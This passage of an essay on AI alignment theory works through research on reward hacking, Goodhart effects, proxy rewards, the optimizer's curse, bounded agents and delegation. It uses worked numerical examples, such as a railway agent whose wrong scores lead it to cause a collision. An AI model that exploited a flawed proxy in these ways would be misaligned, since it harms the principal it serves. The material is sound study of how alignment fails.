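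This argument requires that policies can be varied slightly in every direction, so it does not apply to a finite list of policies. A finite list has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the points representing the policies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition. Small variations are enough for the argument, so the theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

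This makes an exact match look necessary. Nobody can predict the path that training will take through the possible policies, and only equivalence guarantees that no step up by the proxy is a step down for the principal. (Whether an exact match would make it safe to delegate every decision is a separate matter.)

But a hackable proxy may do the principal almost no harm. Suppose the true rewards for three actions A, B and C are (1, 0.6, 0) and the proxy's are (1, 0.59, 0). A gamble that yields A with probability 59.5% and C otherwise is better than B by the proxy but worse by the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Switching from B to the gamble lowers the principal's expected true reward by 0.005. An agent that maximises the proxy chooses A, which is also best for the principal.

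Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". One reason is that a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward can make the proxy hackable even if no agent would ever find that policy. Their example is that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal under a repaired proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired proxy is unhackable on that pair.

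### Proxies that leave something out

The damage can be much worse when a proxy omits something the principal cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early model of this. In the model, the world has several attributes, the principal wants more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower it further to raise one that the proxy includes.

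Their example is a system that recommends content. The principal's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus quality. Suppose the system starts out with a lot of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
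|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps the principal at first, but by the end the principal is worse off than at the start. Someone who checked only the first half of the optimisation would conclude that the proxy works.

The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can fall below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically cause this. Their remedies include having the agent hold the omitted attributes fixed, or having the principal keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment. The second remedy requires an agent that wastes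 nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

A proxy can be catastrophic even if it omits nothing. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a finite set of world states, which the humans and the agent each score from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two scores differ on at most a certain fraction of the states. If the humans give no state a score of 1, a guarantee that allows the scores to differ on even one state also allows a catastrophic proxy, meaning one that drives the humans' expected score to its minimum when optimised enough.

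They illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. The humans score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains collide. The agent scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 1, so it chooses the collision even though it agrees with the humans about the other three settings.

The result is less bleak if the humans regard some states as perfect. The agent can't score the worst state above 1, so a catastrophic scoring must also mark down every perfect state. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect, this takes at least 51 mistakes. In both cases, the theorem shows only that a catastrophic scoring could pass the test, not how likely training is to produce one. The mistake about the collision is also as large as the scale allows.

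### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the principal's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimizes it. In their model, a true reward function gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer conveys some information about this function, and that information determines the proxy. The agent then learns how its policies affect outcomes and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome.

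To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that knows nothing with one that knows everything except what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected reward from such uninformed policies is the "contemporary value". A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the whole world for something nobody wants. The best expected reward from optimising an uninformed reward function is the "primordial value", V̄, which they take to be much lower. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two values.

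Their main theorem is that a proxy that keeps performance at or above the threshold satisfies

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2).

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the required performance is from what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under that objective.

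A simple case shows why there are two factors. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable, and the designer can't tell which ones will be attainable. Imagine that someone sorts all the outcomes at random into a million boxes and opens one, which holds the attainable outcomes. From that box, the agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward. For that outcome to be safe at least half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in about half of the boxes, since any of them might be opened. That takes about 4 bits per box, or 4 million bits in total. The 4 bits are the factor D, which grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The million is 1/p, roughly the number of contingencies the designer must plan for.

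Four million bits is half a megabyte, so the bound becomes prohibitive only with more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of records.

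But specifying a record in full is different from picking out a safe one. If one record in 1,000 were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to pick one out, however long the records were. The estimate of terabytes holds only if safe records are extremely rare. Perhaps they are, since most conceivable records are noise, but the theorem takes their rarity as given.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Real preferences have far more structure. For example, someone who objects to a blackout on Tuesday will object to one on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same except that p is now the chance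 of reaching a group.

They argue that this chance may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The factor 1/p depends heavily on whether that is true. Suppose there are a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable or all unattainable, the chance that the agent can reach at least one is also one in a million, and the factor is still a million. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one with a probability of 63%, and the factor falls to 1.6. "The lights stay on all year" covers a huge number of different records, and a capable grid operator could surely bring about one of them.

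The theorem also assumes that the principal's preferences are independent of what is attainable, although people presumably formed many of their preferences around things they could get. It further assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with the boxes, a designer who could wait until one box was open would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what the principal wants, which their theorem doesn't cover. The theorem is therefore a strong result for a fixed proxy and preferences without much structure. It identifies a way things could go wrong with real preferences, but it doesn't show that any practical amount of data would be too little.

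They also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. Their agent starts with equal probabilities on the best uninformed policies and incurs a penalty for changing those probabilities. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some strength, lets the agent do better than the uninformed policies. This requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. Weak optimisation moves a little probability towards policies with high proxy reward. If those policies are better than average overall, the principal gains, even if the one with the highest proxy reward is disastrous, because its probability is still tiny. But the theorem doesn't specify the right strength, and the gain may be very small.

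### Small errors that cost little

Suppose the agent's expected utility for every policy is within ε of the principal's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the agent chooses the policy it values most, the principal loses at most 2ε compared with the policy the principal values most. This is because the agent can underrate the principal's favourite by at most ε and overrate its own choice by at most ε. For example, if the principal values two policies at 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent is off by 0.05 on each, the agent may value both at 0.5 and choose the second, for a loss of 0.1.

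This requires a common scale for the two measures, and reward functions can look very different without disagreeing about anything. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this problem by putting both functions into a standard form before comparing them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose any policy, and let V(s) be its value from state s under the reward function R. Replace the reward for each action by the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′. This removes any differences due to potential-based shaping or S′-redistribution.
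2. Divide by the size of the result, for example the gap in value between the best and the worst policy. This removes differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions.

The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. With a single state and a policy that picks each action with equal probability, the first step is to subtract the average reward. For (1, 0.6, 0) the average is 0.533, which gives (0.467, 0.067, −0.533). The gap between best and worst is already 1, so no rescaling is needed. The table below compares this true reward with four proxies. Distance is the largest difference between matching entries, and worst-case regret is the most the principal can lose by switching policies without lowering the proxy reward.

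| Proxy reward for A, B and C | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| (70, 50, 20) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.59, 0) | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| (0, 0.4, 1) | 1.07 | 1.00 |

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that in any given environment with finitely many states and actions, worst-case regret is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the STARC distance. Regret here is measured as a share of the gap between the principal's best and worst policies. In the last three rows of the table, the ratio of regret to distance lies between 0.9 and 1.5. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small, and any other measure with this property agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

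STARC distances take into account how much the principal loses when the agent ranks two policies in the opposite order. Measured this way, the possible loss grows gradually as the match gets worse, whereas the theorem about unhackable proxies seemed to imply a sudden jump at any departure from an exact match. The railway agent was never close to a match by this standard. If we treat the four settings as actions and calculate the distance in the same way, its scores are 0.97 away from the humans' scores, even though three of the four scores are identical.

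### Errors that the data don't show

Using these bounds requires showing that the distance is small, which is hard even when the true reward is known. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues tried it with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They compared the true reward with a shaped version of it, so the real distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was about 0.9. For the exact opposite of the true reward, the estimate was 1.7. They think noise inflated all the estimates. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order, but no one could have used them to certify that any of the functions was safe.

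In practice the true reward is unknown, so designers test a learned reward function on examples that people have judged. Suppose a chatbot's reward model scores every answer correctly except for one kind, which it overrates by 10 points and which makes up one in 10,000 of the examples. Its mean squared error on the examples is 100/10,000, or 0.01, so it looks very accurate. But if 10 points are enough to rank that kind of answer first, a chatbot that maximises the score will give it every time, and every answer it gives will be overrated by 10 points.

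*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes this precise for language models. It bounds regret in terms of the error on the sampled data and a "coverage factor". The coverage factor is large, possibly infinite, if optimisation can lead the model to answers that are very rare in the data. In the chatbot example it would be about 10,000.

Better learning methods can't remove this problem in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method there is some true reward for which regret is of the order of

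√(Cε) + R√(C log F / N)

with a probability that stays above some fixed level. Here C measures coverage, ε is the error of the best reward function that the method could have learned, R is the largest possible reward, F is the number of candidate functions, and N is the number of examples. More examples shrink the second term and leave the first as it is. With the chatbot's numbers, the first term is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, exactly the error of 10 points that the test had hidden.

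Finite data can't prove that the match is exact, or even close, without some assumption about how the true reward behaves where examples are scarce. Designers can still choose where to collect examples. *How to post-train on a surrogate* derives a sampling method that minimises an upper bound on regret, which takes into account where optimisation may lead. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that a learned reward should be assessed by the value of the policy it produces, as well as by its accuracy on reference data.

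### How hard the agent optimises

An agent that optimises only weakly stays close to the situations where the designers tested the proxy, so the average error there is a fair guide to what will happen. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the largest errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies systems that generate several answers and keep one with a high score. Its regret analysis averages squared errors, giving large errors more weight as a parameter rises, and in the limit only the largest error counts.

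How much harm a mismatch does depends on whether the highest scores come from high quality or large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for a proxy that differs from the true goal by a random error. If very high values of the goal are more common than very large errors, the options with the best scores are good, and further optimisation helps. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases, the true value falls without limit.

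Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward becomes harmful in small simulated environments. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards at various distances, using a measure from the STARC family, and gradually increased the strength of optimisation. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Geometrically, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the best policy is at one of its corners. If the proxy's direction is only slightly wrong, the same corner is usually best for both rewards, so maximising the proxy does no harm. Beyond a critical angle, a different corner is best for the proxy, and the agent first improves on both rewards before turning towards the wrong corner. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall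 in true reward. But the experiments used random rewards in toy environments, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real systems would run into trouble.

Cross and colleagues recommend another way to limit optimisation, a quantiliser, which picks at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a railway has 1,000 settings and the agent wrongly gives the top score to one that causes a crash. A maximiser chooses that setting every time. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% chooses it 1% of the time, but it also often misses the best setting.

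Even so, an agent that sets the switches 1,000 times a day would cause about ten crashes a day. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, therefore argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for systems that people use millions of times, though he accepts that many applications don't need perfection. Repetition multiplies the benefits as well as the failures, so the principal can still gain far more than it loses if the losses are rare, small and separate. The argument is much stronger for failures that spread from one system to others, which Großmann also discusses, or for a single failure that nobody can undo.

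## Can an agent with exactly the right utility function still do harm?

Suppose a patient values a successful treatment at +10, a failed one at −100 and no treatment at 0, and the agent that decides whether to treat has copied these numbers exactly. The treatment works 80% of the time, so its expected value is 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −12. But the agent believes it works 95% of the time, so it calculates 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 and goes ahead with the treatment.

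By the strict definition, this agent is perfectly aligned with the patient, but the patient would be better off with an agent that had a less accurate copy of their utilities and better statistics. An agent that assigned failure a utility of only −50 but knew the true success rate would calculate an expected utility of 8 − 10 = −2 and leave the patient alone.

Expected utility depends on both utilities and probabilities, but the definition covers only the utilities, so an agent with the right utility function can still do harm if its beliefs are false. Not every false belief leads to harm, though. The treatment breaks even at a success rate of 100/110, or about 91%, so an agent that wrongly estimated the rate at 85% would still be right not to give it.

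### Picking the highest estimate

An agent can also go wrong even when its estimates are correct on average. If it compares several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to take one that it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate expects, on average, 0.85 more than it gets. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for options that differ in value. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73%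 of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

When all three options are worthless, it makes no difference which one the agent takes. The agent does harm when it turns down something better, such as an option certain to be worth 0.5. With one worthless option to consider, the agent will estimate its value above 0.5, and wrongly prefer it, 31% of the time. With three worthless options this happens 67% of the time, and with ten, 97.5%. So an agent that searches more widely without estimating more accurately can serve its principal worse.

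The agent can correct for the optimizer's curse by discounting each estimate according to how noisy it is. If the true values of such options usually vary around 0 by as much as the errors do, the agent should halve every estimate. Smith and Winkler calculated the discount with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the spread of the true values along with the values themselves. But the discount depends on a belief about how much the true values vary, and the agent may be wrong about that too.

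### Different goals for limited agents

A designer who knew about the first agent's overconfidence could compensate by giving it the wrong utilities. If the agent valued a failed treatment at −475, it would calculate 9.5 − 23.75 = −14.25 and refuse to treat. But this works only while the agent is overconfident. If a treatment works 97% of the time and the agent correctly believes this, the patient's expected value is 9.7 − 3 = +6.7, but the agent calculates 9.7 − 14.25 = −4.55 and withholds the treatment.

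Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied this kind of compensation systematically in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They separated the designer's reward function, which measures how well the agent does, from the agent's reward function, which the agent tries to maximise. They then searched for the agent's reward function that led it to score highest on the designer's.

Most of their experiments involved a simulated bird looking for worms. In the first two, the bird lived on a three-by-three grid, where walls turned each row into a dead-end corridor. A worm lay at the far end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

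In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every action looked equally worthless and the bird moved at random. The alternative reward function added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its present location, which made it explore systematically. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights on eating and novelty separately for each planning depth. The bonus made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all, which behaved randomly with either reward. At intermediate depths the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning. At a depth of 8, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the designer's own reward was already optimal.

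The second experiment removed the limit on planning but let the bird see a worm only when standing on it. Sorg and colleagues ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 runs.

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

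The bird with exactly its designer's goal ate fewer than two worms per run, while a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. The first bird did badly because its model of the world treated what it could currently observe as the complete state of the world. The model could record how often the bird had found a worm at the end of a corridor, but not that the bird had just looked there and found nothing. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a dissertation that extends this work, describes such a model as hallucinating worms at the corridor ends, at the rate at which the agent has found them there.

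This probably explains why the bird got stuck. Once it had eaten at the end of one corridor, its model implied that it might find another worm there if it stepped away and came back. In fact, the next worm was always in a different corridor and stayed there until the bird ate it. Each failure lowered the estimated chance of finding a worm in the first corridor, but never to zero, while the estimate for any corridor where the bird had never eaten was zero.

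The tuned reward gave a weight of 0.989 to novelty, meaning doing something the bird hadn't done lately, and only 0.147 to eating. The high weight on novelty drove that bird from corridor to corridor, where it found worms. The unbounded bird did better still, because it kept track of which corridor ends it had checked since its last meal.

In a third experiment, the shorter route to the worm led through a dark room with two locations the bird could not tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues then penalised it for visiting places where its model made errors, and added a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions so that it would build a model in the first place. With these changes, the bird went around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead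 of 0.0138, close to the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoided the room.

These results come from tiny simulated worlds, and the researchers found each reward by running the bird in the same world many times. A designer who can do that already has a lot of information. But the reward tuned for the dark room also helped in a fourth experiment, which replaced the room with a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The designer's reward produced 0.0335 worms per step, the reward tuned for the dark room produced 0.0782, and a reward tuned for the fan did only slightly better, at 0.0806.

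The best reward for a limited agent can reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's simulations, a fish was worth 1 to the designer and a worm 0.04, but the agent could catch a fish only by carrying a worm to the pond without eating it. Learning this took about 12,000 steps, so in runs of 12,000 to 25,000 steps the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward function for those runs strongly rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish. For longer runs, the best reward function did the opposite, and the agent fished once runs reached 26,000 steps. With the best version of the designer's own reward, it fished only once runs reached about 40,000 steps.

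Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this advantage disappears as an agent's limits do. Given the designer's reward, an agent without limits finds the policy that earns the most of it, so no other reward could lead to a better policy. A reward chosen to compensate for a weakness may therefore need replacing once the weakness is gone. If someone improved the novelty-seeking bird's memory but left its reward alone, the bird would still care mostly about novelty.

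Later work has looked at learners whose limits are temporary. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has a teacher observe what the learner currently does and adjust the rewards to suit its progress. Unlike Sorg, Devidze requires the designed rewards to lead to policies that are optimal under the original reward. Adjusting the rewards is meant to help the learner reach such a policy sooner.

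### A language model that must stay close to its starting point

Companies often adjust a language model by rewarding it for answers that users prefer while penalising it for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The penalty helps to keep its language fluent. If β is the strength of the penalty, the adjusted probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β).

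*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the user's true utility is then usually the wrong reward to give the model. In the paper's example, the original model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2. With β = 1 and those values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, the model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the user's average utility rises to 1.69.

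The rewards (0, 3) equal 3 × (1, 2) − 3. This is a positive affine transformation of the user's utilities, so the two reward functions are the same under the strict definition. They lead to different behaviour because the penalty stays the same size when the rewards are tripled, so it matters a third as much.

The designers can't raise the rewards without limit, because the model might then drift into incoherent answers that happen to score well. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward at B. They prove that the best reward function between 0 and B gives B to answers above some threshold of true utility and 0 to answers below it, with possible exceptions for ties at the threshold. This threshold equals the average utility the model ends up delivering.

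This discards much of the information about the user's preferences. Suppose the original model gives three answers equally often, their utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0, β is 1 and B is 3. The best rewards are 3, 0 and 0, so the middle answer gets the same reward as the worst one, and the average utility is about 0.94. If the designers scale the true utilities to fill the range, making the rewards 3, 1.8 and 0, the model gives the middle answer more often and the average utility is about 0.87.

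Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the rule on models with about 8 billion parameters. In one setting, the average score was 2.95 for the original model, 3.26 with the usual rewards and 3.40 with the reshaped ones. GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good as those from each rival method in about two thirds of comparisons on average. This gain is modest because ties count in the new method's favour. The scores also come from a learned reward model rather than real users.

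### When equivalent rewards stop being equivalent

Potential-based shaping, the other change to a reward function that is supposed to be harmless, also affects limited agents. Suppose an agent plans d steps ahead and ignores everything later. The shaping terms along a plan then add up to

γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

The second term is the same for every plan. The first term vanishes for an agent that counts the whole future, but here it depends on the last state the agent looks at, which differs from plan to plan. As Sorg points out, shaping therefore has the same effect as a common technique in chess programs, which search a few moves ahead and then add a rough score for the position reached.

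Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The right door gives nothing at first and 10 on the following step, which makes it worth 9. An agent that plans one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and goes left. Now let the potential of each state be the highest value attainable from it: 9 at the start, 0 behind the left door and 10 behind the right. The shaped reward is 1 + 0 − 9 = −8 for going left and 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 for going right, so the same agent goes right.

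In general, if the potential is the optimal value function, the action with the highest expected immediate shaped reward is the best action overall, so a one-step planner behaves optimally. But a designer who knew the optimal value function would already have solved the problem. A bad potential can mislead the agent. If the designer assigns a potential of 20 to an empty side room and 0 to every other state, a one-step planner will choose to enter the room over any immediate reward below 18.

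Even the ideal potential may not be enough if the agent has other limits. Many planners estimate the value of a plan from random samples. They take the highest of several noisy estimates at each stage, so the optimizer's curse arises during planning. Shaping can't fully correct this, because it adjusts two plans of the same length by the same amount if they start and end in the same states. An unrestricted reward function can also depend on the route between those states. Sorg found that tuned rewards of this kind outperformed shaping in several environments, including the board game Othello.

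Shaping also changes how an agent behaves while it learns by trial and error, even if it reaches the same final policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several common learning methods, adding a shaping term has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the agent's behavior. If all its estimates start at 0 and the designer adds 2 to every reward, the first action it tries may look better than everything untried, and it may stick with that action for a long time. If the designer instead subtracts 2, untried actions look better and the agent explores more.

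### When to delegate every decision

Suppose the principal and the agent have the same utility function, and the principal may either make a decision or let the agent make it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when the principal should be willing to hand over any decision whatever. The condition is total trust: whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t. In symbols, with E for the agent's expectation and E_π for the principal's,

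E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If the treatments that the medical agent rates at 95% or higher actually work 80% of the time, a principal who knows this does not totally trust the agent.

A simpler condition would be that the principal adopts the agent's probabilities on learning them. Dorst and colleagues reject it as too strong, because an agent may be unsure whether its own probabilities are the right ones, and a principal who learns them then has information that the agent lacks. Under a popular weaker condition, the principal adopts the probabilities that the agent would have if it also learned what its own probabilities were. But that allows the principal to "defer" to an agent that always gives the true answer a probability of 20% and the false one 80%. Such an agent would lose every even bet it took, and total trust rules it out.

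On a single question, the principal can trust an agent whose probabilities are somewhat off. *Local Trust*, a blog post, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something, and to whom you should nevertheless hand over any bet on that question, if you have to choose before hearing her forecast. To see how this can happen, suppose that an agent gives a forecast of 75% on 100 occasions and is right on 70 of them, and gives 95% on another 100 and is right every time. Its forecasts of at least 75% are right 85% of the time. If a bet requires a 72% chance to break even, the agent loses a little on the first group and gains much more on the second. (A principal who could hear each forecast first would do better still, by refusing the bet at 75%.)

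Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend the analysis to agents whose utilities may also differ from the principal's. They assume that the agent knows its own beliefs and utilities, and that the range of possible decisions is wide. The principal should then be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every preference between acts that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. Having the same utilities is not enough, because the two must also agree about which events are more likely.

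The condition is so strict because it covers every possible decision, so a single bad one violates it, as with the unhackable proxies of the previous section. The proof shows how to construct such a decision. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the agent has beliefs and utilities that would lead it to choose b where the principal, knowing this, would choose a. In the constructed decision, one option leads to a and the other to b if the agent has those beliefs and utilities, and both lead to the same result if it doesn't. Delegating this decision makes no difference to the principal in 999 cases out of 1,000 and leaves the principal worse off in the other.

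People delegate particular tasks under much weaker conditions. Herrmann and colleagues mention investors who use a financial adviser despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more. In another of their examples, a bet on rain, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and the principal is sure that it will rain if the agent says 60% and stay dry if the agent says 40%. Whatever the odds of the bet, the principal does at least as well by letting the agent decide. If the bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is at least 90%, the agent will turn it down even when rain is certain, but the principal would have turned it down too.

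An agent may also have better options than the principal. If the worst investment open to the agent returns 5% and the best one open to the principal returns 2%, the principal should delegate even to an agent that tries to minimise the return. Having more options can also do harm, because the agent may get into situations, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, that the principal would never have faced.

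### Failures of capability

A defender of the strict definition can reply that none of these agents is misaligned, because alignment is about which objective an agent has, and how well the agent achieves it is a matter of capability. The medical agent has the right objective but achieves it badly, so it needs better data rather than a different utility function.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds of agent respond differently to evidence and to greater capability. If someone shows the medical agent a reliable trial with a success rate of 80%, it will stop giving the treatment, whereas an agent that didn't mind failures would continue. An agent with the principal's utility function, accurate beliefs and unlimited planning does as well for the principal as any agent with the same information and options could. An agent with a badly wrong utility function may do more damage as it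 becomes more capable.

But it is often hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. The medical agent expected +4.5 because it overestimated the treatment's chances. An agent that knew the true chances but valued a failure at −17.5 would also expect 8 − 3.5 = +4.5. Someone who saw only that the agent gave this treatment could not tell whether it held a false belief or was indifferent to the patient.

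In some cases it isn't clear where the objective ends and the limits begin. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant whose reward is 10 for a satisfied user, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of satisfying the user and a 10% chance of leaving them dissatisfied, for an expected reward of 7. A highly detailed answer has a 95% chance of satisfying them and a 5% chance of leaving them very dissatisfied, for an expected reward of 4.5. The user leaves when their accumulated satisfaction runs out. It is now 10, and the assistant has one answer left.

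Since the process stops for the assistant at zero, it can lose at most 10. It values the moderate answer at 9 − 1 = 8 and the detailed one at 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so it gives the detailed answer. Its principal may have to bear the whole loss of 100, much as a firm's owners may be liable for debts that its trading program never has to pay. The assistant has the principal's reward function but maximises a version of it with the large losses cut off. One could call the assistant aligned but in a bad situation, or misaligned. The same goes for the language model with a penalty for leaving its starting point. Its reward function may match the user's utility exactly, but it maximises reward minus penalty, which doesn't match.

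The reply also suggests that making a well-matched agent more capable will make it safer. That is true if the agent loses all its limits, but removing one limit at a time can make matters worse. The bird with the designer's reward could plan without limit, but because it could not see or remember where the worms were, it ate about 1/700 as many as a bird that moved at random. In a related experiment with the same restricted sight, Sorg found that birds with the designer's reward did worse when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one.

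## What can go wrong between two parties who want exactly the same thing?

When the principal and the agent both act, the result depends on the combination of their actions. In each outcome of a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so no player has a reason to work against another. In the game below, the principal and the agent each go left or right without seeing what the other does. Each number is the payoff that both receive.

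| | Agent goes left | Agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Principal goes left | 10 | 0 |
| Principal goes right | 0 | 6 |

Both would prefer to meet on the left, but suppose roadworks blocked the left-hand route for a month and both got used to going right. The route is now open again, and both know it. If either switches to the left alone, the payoff falls from 6 to 0. So each keeps going right because the other does, and they get 4 less each time than if they met on the left. This happens even though they have the same utility function, are right about the payoffs, and each make the best choice given what the other is doing.

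A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. This game has three, which are left-left, right-right, and one in which each player goes left at random with a probability of 3/8. In the third, either choice brings 3.75 on average (10 × 3/8 for left, 6 × 5/8 for right), so neither player gains by changing, although both would be better off in either of the other equilibria.

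The agent's break-even point is also 3/8. If it thinks the principal is less likely than that to go left, it should go right. Its best action therefore depends on what it expects the principal to do, which their shared utility function doesn't determine. The difficulty disappears if the agent can see the principal's move first, or if one of them makes both choices. It is harder to avoid when each knows something the other doesn't.

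### Teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such cases. Radner (2018) defines a team, in a dictionary entry, as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives the formal version. The world is in some state s, and all members assign it the same probability p(s). Member i makes an observation ηᵢ(s) and follows a rule δᵢ, which turns the observation into a decision. The team looks for the rules that maximise

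Σ p(s) × u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δ_N(η_N(s))),

where the sum runs over all states. The shared probabilities matter as much as the shared u, since members with different beliefs could disagree about which rules are best.

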